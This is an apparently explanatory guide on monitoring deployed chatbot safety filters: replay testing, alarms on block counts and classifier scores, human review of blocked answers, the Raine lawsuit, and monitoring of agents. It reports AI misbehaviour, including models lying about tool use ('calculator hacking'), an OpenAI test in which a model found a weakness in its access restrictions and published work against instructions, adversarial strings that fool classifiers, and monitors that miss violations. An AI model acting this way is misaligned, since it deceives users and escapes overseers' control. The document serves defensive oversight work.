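With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was almost indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. A deployer that tested only this setting would probably have approved the harmful version. If the deployer later turned reasoning off to save money, harmful answers would rise sharply with no change in the model's weights, the users or the filter. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall at 75% from 21 points to 5. Every log entry should therefore record the reasoning setting, and a replay should cover each setting the product might use.

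Fine-tuning on harmless material can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. After training on correct medical advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19 percentage points lower than the original model's, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning was 31 points lower. These figures come from only 35 requests, and Kaplan treats them as exploratory, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents has good reason to run a replay before release.

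An overall score can hide such a change. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, Qwen's overall score fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, within the margin of error, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. A deployer should therefore compare the results for each harm category separately.

Kaplan also asked every version each question twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Moving the same model to another server could also shift the results by up to about 3 points. A deployer can run the same test by sending its prompts to the current model twice, and should run the old and new models side by side on the same equipment where possible.

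Using the same judge for both versions removes some of its errors from the comparison. Its false positives largely cancel out, but if it misses some harmful answers, the measured change will be smaller than the true one. The measured change is the true change multiplied by (Se − FPR), the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. The classifier Kaplan used for medical advice recognised 77% of known harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as about 7.7. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they stay the same, except for changes that fall entirely in its blind spots, but this is only partly right for a judge that misses some harmful answers. Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later.

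The study covers two small models that Kaplan damaged on purpose, so the effects may differ in size in a commercial model after a routine update.

### Replaying real conversations

Another weakness of prompts written as tests is that the model may recognise them and behave differently. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's live conversations to test their predictions.

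They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. The main test was GPT-5.4, whose behaviour they predicted by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2. They revised these predictions after the release but before looking at the results. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
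|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger and involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would become rarer, but it became more than three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

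The method was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between two models, the method predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused problems before, was right in 7. For smaller changes, the method was often worse than assuming the old rate would continue. Across all 20 behaviours, it showed no advantage over that assumption on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance.

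To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the live rates came from the test set-up. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations, where only the conversations were different. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up, and without the set-up errors the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that their software generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

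Other deployers can use the same check. Before testing a new model, they can replay recent prompts to the current model and compare the results with its logged answers. If the rates differ, something in the set-up is wrong, such as a missing system prompt or a search tool that returns different pages.

The rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change between models, but for the behaviours that changed most, it was smaller. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. Comparing one week before a release with one week after is therefore risky, and several weeks of earlier data give a better idea of normal variation.

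Williams and colleagues do not say whether their checks examined answers before or after output filtering. In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain that the live rates came from the "full safety-sampling stack" and reflect the deployed system, not the model alone. They do not explain how they counted answers that a filter had blocked or replaced. The published rates may therefore be closer to the rate of harmful answers that got past the filter than to the rate of all harmful answers the model wrote. To study the model itself, a deployer should score the raw outputs of the replay and record the filter's decisions separately.

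By contrast, OpenAI says in a system card that it leaves system-level safeguards out of its tests on difficult production conversations, to examine the model's underlying behaviour. Such tests cannot predict the effect of a filter that changes at the same time as the model, which may be one reason the older method predicted live rates less accurately.

Using real conversations seems to solve most of the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of live ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

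A replay covers only one answer at a time, and the earlier turns in the conversation come from the old model. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People may also use a new model differently, for example by giving it harder tasks, and old conversations won't reflect this.

Replaying an agent is harder because its commands could do real damage. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of the commands. When this model had only basic information, a judge shown a real and an imitated session mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

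A deployer with no stored conversations, such as one launching a new product, could start with public ones. OpenAI's researchers tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

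### Setting an alarm on the number of blocks

Replays and rescoring take time, so a deployer needs a quick way to tell when they are worth doing. One option is a control chart, a method from factory quality control. The deployer calculates the average number of blocks over several normal weeks, then sets limits three standard deviations above and below it. The deployer investigates any count outside the limits.

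If blocks occur independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is roughly the square root of the average count. For an average of 2,000 blocks a week, that is about 45, so the limits, set three standard deviations from the average, are 1,866 and 2,134. A count would fall outside them by chance about once in 370 weeks.

The same rule is much less sensitive for small counts. At 2,000 blocks a week, a 7% rise crosses the upper limit. For a harm category with 20 blocks a week, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the count has to rise by 67% to cross it. Adding four weeks together reduces the required rise to about 34% but delays the alarm.

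The chart would raise an alarm if the filter blocked 3,000 answers, whatever the reason. It would not raise one in the most dangerous situation, where the model writes twice as many harmful answers and the filter catches only half, because 2,110 blocks is within the limits. The deployer needs a second chart for leaks, based on labelled samples of delivered answers. A tenfold increase should be obvious in a sample that normally contains about 20 leaks.

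A few problems can cause false alarms. If traffic grows by 10%, blocks will rise to about 2,200 even if nothing else changes, so the block rate is usually better to chart than the count. Blocks also come in bursts when one user keeps trying, so the standard deviation is larger than the square root of the count. To allow for this, the deployer can count each user only once a week or calculate the standard deviation from the normal weeks. With 50 charts for different categories and languages, it should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks.

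A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes. Each week, the deployer works out how many standard deviations the count is above average, subtracts a small allowance such as 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. Suppose blocks settle at around 2,090 a week, two standard deviations above average. Most weeks will stay within the ordinary limits, but the total will grow by about 1.5 a week and pass an alarm level of 5 in the fourth week. A second running total can track falls in the same way.

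### Setting an alarm on the filter's scores

The filter's scores can change before the number of blocks does. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores:

1. Save a reference set of scores from a normal period.
2. Take a window of the most recent scores, such as the last 100.
3. For each possible score, calculate what share of each set is at or below it.
4. Find the largest difference between the two shares.
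5. Raise an alarm if this difference is above a set threshold.

For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below 0.05, the difference at that score is 0.20. The test is sensitive to any change in the scores, including changes unrelated to harm.

Leong tested this method on four safety classifiers in a June 2026 study. In each test, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest difference in each, and chose the value that only 3% of them exceeded.

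The 800 tests covered combinations of classifier, type of change, window size and random order. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of only harmless prompts produced no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. No change went undetected, and all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching harmless stream.

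The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. With Llama Guard, it took about 94 prompts to detect a switch to Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but only 28 to detect a switch to prompts containing strings of characters designed to fool a filter. A threshold or window that works well for one filter may therefore work badly for another.

A deployer should expect less favourable results than these. Leong scored prompts, not answers, and constructed the changes artificially, completely replacing harmless reference prompts with mostly harmful ones. The alarms also show only that the scores changed, not that the classifiers became less accurate. In one type of test, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the program cut off every text after 1,000 characters. This left two thirds of the texts with nothing harmful in them, yet the alarm still went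 off because their scores differed from those of the reference prompts.

Gradual or partial changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the KS test detected the change at least 80% of the time only when about 20% or more of the prompts were of the new kind. CUSUM could detect a change in 4% of the prompts, but took about 930 prompts to do so.

Harmful answers in the chatbot example are far rarer than that. If they doubled from 0.11% to 0.22% of all answers, the two sets of scores would differ by at most about 0.001. The KS test would need roughly three million scores in each set to distinguish that difference from chance. The test is more useful for detecting an updated filter or a large change in traffic. It works better for harmful answers if the deployer applies it only to answers that score above 0.30. The example has about 10,000 of these a week, and the same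 doubling would produce a difference of about 0.07 among them, which is easy to detect.

Mixed traffic causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Leong set a threshold using one kind of harmless prompt, then tested it on a mixture that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The share of harmless streams that raised an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong reset the threshold using the mixed prompts, the share fell to 2.6%. On this traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms almost all the time in one run but was hardly affected in another. A deployer should therefore set and test any such threshold on its own traffic, including weekends and busy periods.

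Score alarms can also fail when someone deliberately fools the filter. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added strings that made one classifier rate them as safe. Most of their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the KS test on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 trials. Comparing the classifier's scores with Llama Guard's worked better, revealing 37 prompts in a larger set of 49 that the first classifier had rated as safe after such an attack. A deployer could chart how often its filter and a second classifier disagree, although an attacker who knows about both may be able to fool both.

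Where harmless traffic changes slowly over months, Leong recommends updating the reference scores, which reduces false alarms. But a slow deterioration in the model would then gradually become part of the reference. Comparing new scores with both the updated reference set and a fixed one can reveal such a deterioration.

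## Reviewing blocked answers

A control chart or a replay can show that blocks have risen, but people have to read the blocked answers to find out whether the filter was right to stop them. A fixed procedure keeps reviewers from picking the cases that look interesting or learning in advance what the filter decided, either of which would make their results impossible to compare from week to week.

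### Choosing what to read

The chatbot in the earlier examples has 2,000 blocked answers a week, which is more than most teams can read. A weekly queue might look like this:

| Group | Answers in the group | Number read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe blocks | 50 | All 50 | Find cases that need action |
| Other blocks | 1,950 | 200 at random | Estimate the share of false blocks |
| Delivered answers scoring 0.50 to 0.60 | 1,000 | 100 at random | See what a stricter threshold would catch |

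The deployer has to define "most severe" in advance, for example as any block for weapons or child safety and any score above 0.95. Reviewers read all of these answers because any of them may need action the same day. The labels for these answers should stay out of the random sample's results. The filter is probably right more often about extreme cases, so including them would make it look more accurate than it is.

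The queue includes answers just below the blocking threshold of 0.60 because a filter can rate harmful text too low. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated the content's severity. A deployer still needs wider samples of delivered answers to estimate how much harmful text reaches users.

### Labelling without the filter's verdict

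The review tool should hide the filter's decision, its scores and the message the user received, because a reviewer who knows that the filter blocked an answer may look for reasons to agree. Hiding the decision achieves nothing if every answer in the queue was blocked, so the tool must also include delivered answers, in random order. These can include the 100 answers from just below the threshold, and another 100 ordinary ones would make guessing harder. An answer that breaks off mid-sentence also reveals the decision, so the deployer could cut some of the delivered answers short.

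Reviewers need to see the user's request and the earlier conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's filters, compared a classifier that read each answer together with the request against an older system that judged the two separately. Per attempt, testers found serious weaknesses in the new classifier about half as often as in the older one. A reviewer who reads only the answer could miss the same kinds of harm as the older system.

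The written policy should list what the product allows as well as what it forbids. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its earlier filters from such a document, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers considered the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. Reviewers given only the forbidden subjects would probably be too strict as well.

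For each answer, the reviewer chooses "harmful", "harmless" or "can't tell" and names the rule they used to decide. "Can't tell" is mainly for fragments, where the harmful part may never have been written. The deployer should report the "can't tell" answers separately, since counting them all as harmless or all as harmful can change the result considerably.

Two people should label the same answers independently, at least for part of the queue. Suppose they both call 90 of the 200 random blocks harmless, both call 90 harmful and disagree about 20. They agree on 90%, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

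kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most for delivered answers, because nearly all of them are harmless. If two reviewers each call 10 of 1,000 delivered answers harmful, but have only five of those answers in common, they agree on 99% of the sample. Kappa is about 0.5, which better reflects how little they agree about which answers are harmful.

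A third person can settle disagreements between reviewers, but the record should keep the original labels. If reviewers keep disagreeing about the same kind of answer, the policy is probably unclear. After the deployer rewrites the rule, reviewers should relabel some older answers. Otherwise, a shift in the labels caused by the new wording may look like a change in the filter.

### What 200 reviewed blocks can establish

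Suppose the third reviewer splits the 20 disagreements evenly, so that 100 of the 200 random blocks are false. The estimated share of false blocks is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 points, so the 95% range is 43% to 57%.

For the 1,950 blocks in the group, that means roughly 850 to 1,100 were false. This range is slightly narrower than the percentages would give because the sample covers a tenth of the group. If reviewers also found that 10 of the 50 severe blocks were false, the deployer can add 10 with no margin of error, because the reviewers read all 50. The best estimate for the week is then 985 false blocks.

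The formula accounts for random sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. The count was 100, but it would have been 90 if the third reviewer had always sided with the stricter colleague, and 110 if they had always sided with the more lenient one.

The reviewers may conclude that about half of the answers blocked that week were harmless. They should report the false positive rate of about 0.1% next to this figure, or readers may think the filter blocks half of all harmless answers.

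Reviewers cannot use the 200 labels to estimate how many harmful answers the filter missed, because the sample includes only answers it flagged. They would also need a comparison with an earlier period to tell whether the model has become more harmful. Results for small categories are very uncertain. If only 20 of the 200 blocks were for hate and 10 of those were false, the true share of false blocks in that category could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

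A filter can be well set even if half of its blocks are false. A deployer might accept one false block for each set of weapon instructions the filter stops, but not for each mild insult.

### Deciding what to change

Once the labels are final, reviewers can look at the filter's scores and decisions to try to work out the causes. Each possible response needs its own evidence.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
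|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Labels from both sides of it, to estimate the effect on false blocks and leaks |
| Fix the filter | Mistakes with a common cause, such as a subject, a language or a software fault |
| Change the system prompt | Harmful answers concentrated in one kind of request, and a replay in which the new wording reduces them |
| Retrain or roll back the model | A replay in which the new model gives more harmful answers than the old one, scored by a frozen filter |
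| Act on an account | Repeated or severe violations that a person has confirmed in context |
| Report an incident | A confirmed case that meets a legal duty or the deployer's written criteria |

One severe case can be enough to justify banning a user or reporting an incident. Decisions that affect everyone who uses the product should be based on a pattern across several cases.

Suppose 60 of the 200 random blocks in the example scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and reviewers judged 54 of them harmless and six harmful. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would deliver about 530 more harmless answers a week, but also about 60 more harmful ones, increasing weekly leaks from about 111 to 170. Because the sample contains only six harmful answers, the increase could be anywhere from about 20 to 125, so the deployer should label more answers from that score range before deciding.

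Lowering the threshold to 0.50 looks worse. If four of the 100 answers from just below the threshold were harmful, the change would stop about 40 more harmful answers a week and about 960 harmless ones.

Many false blocks come from faults that changing the moderation threshold would not fix. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, a developer complained that an app could not use most of its generated pictures, including harmless ones of burgers and a map. The developer first blamed an overly strict filter, but further investigation suggested that the main cause was the AI agent, which kept moving the files into the wrong folders.

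A software fault can also let harmful text through after a classifier correctly flags an answer. During testing of an early version of Anthropic's filter, one tester seemed to have defeated it completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had worked, but the surrounding program could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer, so retraining the classifier would not have helped. A paired record would reveal this kind of fault because the delivered output would continue past the point of the block.

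### Counting false blocks before a filter goes live

AWS recommends using detect mode to look for a filter's mistakes before it starts blocking. Reviewers can label a sample of what the filter flags, and they see fewer fragments because the model finishes every answer.

If the product already has a filter, the old one can continue to block while the new one runs in detect mode on the same raw outputs. Reviewers then need to read only the answers on which the two disagree:

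| | Answers in a week | Reviewed | Harmless | Estimated harmless | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters flag | 1,100 | 0 | | | |
| Only the old filter flags | 900 | 100 | 90 | 810 | 90 |
| Only the new filter flags | 500 | 100 | 80 | 400 | 100 |

Switching to the new filter would unblock 810 harmless answers but block 400 others, so false blocks would fall by about 410 a week. It would miss 90 harmful answers that the old filter caught, but catch 100 that the old one missed. The margin of error on each difference is about 60, so the fall in false blocks is clear, but the net gain of ten harmful answers caught could easily be chance.

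A product with no filter yet is harder to test safely because users would receive the harmful answers. The deployer could start with staff accounts or stored answers. Counts from detect mode may also underestimate the number of blocks after launch, because people often rephrase a blocked request and can trigger several more.

Anthropic has published figures from similar tests of its own filters. Its first prototype, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public product. For the January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues built a new version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

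The researchers had expanded the list of permitted subjects, trained on more varied examples and reset the thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the filters could add at most 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from the public WildChat collection. Part of the fall from 44% came from the narrower subject. When the researchers used the improved method for all four kinds of weapon, the rate was about 1.74%. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, which the overall figure doesn't show.

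The January 2026 successor ran on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", much like detect mode. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure counted conversations, not queries, and came from a filter with different rules. Their own comparison of four systems is more useful:

| System | Live queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the older system |
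|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap first check, then a larger classifier | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the older one, but more than either intermediate design. Its main advantages were that it used little compute and resisted attacks better. Its lightweight first check used the model's internal activity to pick out suspicious traffic, about 5.5% of the total, and sent it to the larger classifier, but most of that traffic still passed.

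Both papers discuss these rates as false positives, but the figures count every refusal, correct or not, and the filters can also stop a request before the model answers. The final system's rate of 0.05% therefore means that it wrongly refused at most one query in 2,000. Finding the true figure would require reviewing the flagged conversations.

### Accounts, incidents and appeals

One user's blocked answers may together show a pattern that no single answer does. On Azure, Microsoft offers a list of potentially abusive users that gives each one a score from 0 to 1 and the share of their requests that were abusive. The deployer has to send a random ID for each user and provide its own database for the results. A novelist or a security researcher might get a high score for legitimate work, and Microsoft advises checking other evidence before slowing or suspending anyone's access.

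Microsoft also monitors Azure OpenAI for abuse by customers, and its authorised employees may read the prompts and answers that it flags. They look for breaches of Microsoft's terms, so a deployer can't rely on them to find wrongly blocked answers. Customers that handle sensitive material can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes this human review if Microsoft approves. Opting out doesn't affect the deployer's own logs or the need to review them.

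Banning a user and alerting the police are separate decisions. OpenAI described how it handled both in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about an account belonging to the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it did not identify credible and imminent planning. Reviewers should record their answer to each question, with their reasons, while they have the evidence in front of them. They should also remember that after a ban, the deployer can no longer see what the person does.

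Users need a way to challenge mistakes. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions and reviews the appeals to confirm the outcome. Its bans can extend to a person's other accounts, so one wrong decision can do a lot of harm. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal and see the whole conversation as well as the flagged answer.

A link in the substitute message could carry the request ID, so that a reviewer can find the record before the text expires. Successful appeals are a good source of false blocks to investigate, but a poor measure of how many false blocks there are, because most people will rephrase the question or leave, and determined abusers may appeal everything.

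### Protecting reviewers

Reading everything the filter rates as most severe can harm reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators that the work had damaged their mental health. A deployer should tell reviewers what they may see, limit their time on the worst material, let them decline categories and pay for counselling. The review tool can show images small, blurred and without colour until the reviewer chooses otherwise. A second person usually needs to read only a sample of the severe cases to measure agreement between reviewers.

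Some material should never enter the ordinary queue because reviewers may not lawfully keep or share it. The main example is child sexual abuse imagery, which has its own reporting and preservation rules. OpenAI (2025) detects it with a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Such automatic checks can divert many images before a reviewer opens them.

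If a reviewer does come across one, they should stop and alert the person responsible for such reports. They should not take a screenshot, download the file or send it to a colleague for a second opinion. The weekly figures can include the case as a count, without the image.

### Flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

A filter can also flag a danger correctly without anyone acting on it. Matthew and Maria Raine alleged this in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It says that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than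 20 a week by April 2025.

According to the complaint, OpenAI never stopped any of the conversations, although it could have and already blocked requests for copyrighted text. The complaint also says that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm. It presents the scores as real-time records but attributes the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which anyone can run on old messages, so it is unclear whether the live system produced the same results.

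OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, saying that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which the family's lawyer called "disturbing", according to PC Gamer. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

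No court has yet settled these claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January a judge joined 13 cases, including Raine, for shared proceedings. A second judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was still under way on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) appeared.

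If the allegations are accurate, a review limited to blocked answers would have missed the case, because the system blocked nothing. The queue therefore also needs messages and answers that the filter flagged but let through. Even then, random sampling could hide the pattern. If reviewers read a tenth of all flagged messages, they would probably see only one or two of a user's 20 flagged messages from that week and not know about the rest.

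A deployer can deal with this by counting each user's flags over time and sending the whole conversation to a trained reviewer once the count passes a set number. The rule has to specify who will act, how quickly and what they may do, such as showing crisis contacts or ending the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes in May meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. Counting flags would still miss a user whose most dangerous messages score close to zero, as the last photograph did, according to the complaint, unless earlier messages had already led someone to look.

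## What the logs miss

Reviewers can label every blocked answer correctly and still miss harm that the filter never flagged. Some of this harm is in the stored text but goes unnoticed. Some can be found only by reading a whole conversation or checking what an agent did.

### Harm the filter cannot recognise

Comparing the raw log with what users receive reveals only the answers that the filter stopped or edited. A filter may be good at spotting weapon instructions but miss the affectionate messages that a romance scammer sends to victims. Those messages reach the user unchanged, so they are in the raw log but don't show up in the comparison. The block rate may not reveal the problem either, because it can stay almost level while the filter's sensitivity falls and the number of harmful answers that get through rises tenfold.

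The risk is greatest just after a new model arrives. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on AI companies' public statements, of how those companies supervise their coding agents. A new model behaves differently from the old one immediately, but its monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them. An output filter can become outdated in the same way.

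A second classifier can find harmful answers that the filter missed, but it works well only if it makes different mistakes. In the chatbot example, the filter misses 111 harmful answers a week. Suppose the second classifier catches 80% of harmful answers overall. If its errors are unrelated to the filter's, it will find about 89 of the 111. If the two were trained on similar data, it might find only 30% of them, or about 33. The deployer sees only those 33 and may conclude that the filter misses very little.

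The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that models from the same family could fail together. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a news report in Portuguese, covers an AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of simulated tasks. It failed to flag 19% of those in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the full written reasoning. These figures don't measure whether related models fail together, because the same model did the checking both times.

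The second classifier should therefore come from a different developer and, if possible, use different training data. The deployer can test it on leaks that reviewers found without its help. Tests written by an AI need the same caution. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that if agents write much of a company's code and tests, the tests will have the same consistent blind spots as the code.

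Training a classifier for the product helps mainly with harm that someone has already identified. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of unsafe conversations in a set where people had tried to provoke a model. In a different set, made up of single questions and answers, a small classifier trained on similar examples caught nearly all the unsafe ones. Training may not explain this difference, because one set may have been harder than the other. The second result is also weak evidence of how well a trained classifier would catch harm unlike its training examples.

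The best remedy for unfamiliar harm is still to have people read a random sample of delivered answers, including those with the lowest scores. Because reviewers judge answers against the written policy, they also need an "other concern" label for harm that the policy doesn't mention. Once someone has identified a new kind of misuse, the deployer can search the stored raw outputs for earlier cases, which a log of blocks alone would not allow. The search covers only text the deployer still has. Reviewers will also miss harm they don't know enough to recognise, such as a slightly wrong drug dose.

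### Harm spread over a conversation

A man asks a chatbot when a gym class finishes, then which car parks are nearby, then how to find out who owns a particular car. Each answer would be harmless for most users, but together they could help him follow a former partner. The filter passes all three, so the logged outputs match what he receives.

The user's situation can matter as much as the sequence. Advice on fasting may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder ten messages earlier. Reviewers need to connect the answers to find such cases, so each paired record also needs a conversation ID and the random code that stands for the user.

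The deployer can then check whole conversations. Schirmer and colleagues tested a method in which a classifier reads the entire conversation so far after every turn and estimates the probability that it is safe. The system raises an alarm the first time that probability falls below a threshold.

Repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags a harmless conversation 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation of 20 turns has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. The researchers allow for this by setting the threshold on complete conversations:

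1. Collect *n* conversations that people have labelled harmless.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate *R*, the share of them that would raise an alarm at any turn.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than the false alarm rate the deployer will accept.

The extra 1 in the formula allows for the limited number of labelled conversations. To limit the false alarm rate to 1%, the deployer needs at least 99 labelled harmless conversations, even if none of them raises an alarm, and for 0.1% it needs at least 999. On average, the false alarm rate for new conversations will stay within the limit, provided that they resemble the labelled ones. If a different group of users arrives, the guarantee no longer holds and the deployer has to label a new set.

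If the chatbot's million weekly answers belong to 200,000 conversations, even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce nearly 2,000 false alarms a week. That is about as many as all the blocked answers, and each false alarm takes longer to review than a blocked answer. Limiting false alarms also doesn't make the classifier better at recognising harm. With Llama Guard, the method still missed more than a fifth of the unsafe conversations.

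The model itself may refuse a request because the broader context suggests danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context instead of an explicit request. A refusal creates no difference between the logged output and what the user receives, so a deployer that tracks only that difference would not see this improvement.

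People can avoid a conversation-level check by starting a new chat for each question. The user code lets the deployer link those chats, with some loss of privacy, but not chats from other accounts or other companies' products. An illness that the user never mentions also won't appear in any log.

### Actions that no text filter holds back

An agent can do damage without writing anything a content filter would flag. IT Brief New Zealand describes an internal test in which OpenAI told a model to report its results on an AI training benchmark only in Slack. The model followed the benchmark's public instructions instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then posted its work to a public code repository. The post was the kind of technical work the benchmark requires, so a filter for harmful text would probably not have stopped it.

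Checks on single actions can miss such behaviour too, because each command may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI responded with a monitor that examines the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. For the public release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company monitored all use of the model with tools for misalignment, although it said this took significant computing power.

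The monitor can act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor checks it. The company still advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions. If an alert contains `request_paused: true`, OpenAI has registered a block, but the company warns that this doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions.

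The deployer has to compare the model's instructions with the tools' records, such as a database's list of deletions or a mail server's list of sent messages. The alert includes a request ID and a response ID for finding the right entries. The IDs matter because the alert's `reason` field can be empty, for example when the customer has zero data retention.

Delays also occur inside AI companies. According to the Oxford and SaferAI study, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review comes about 30 minutes later. By then, someone may already have merged the agent's code.

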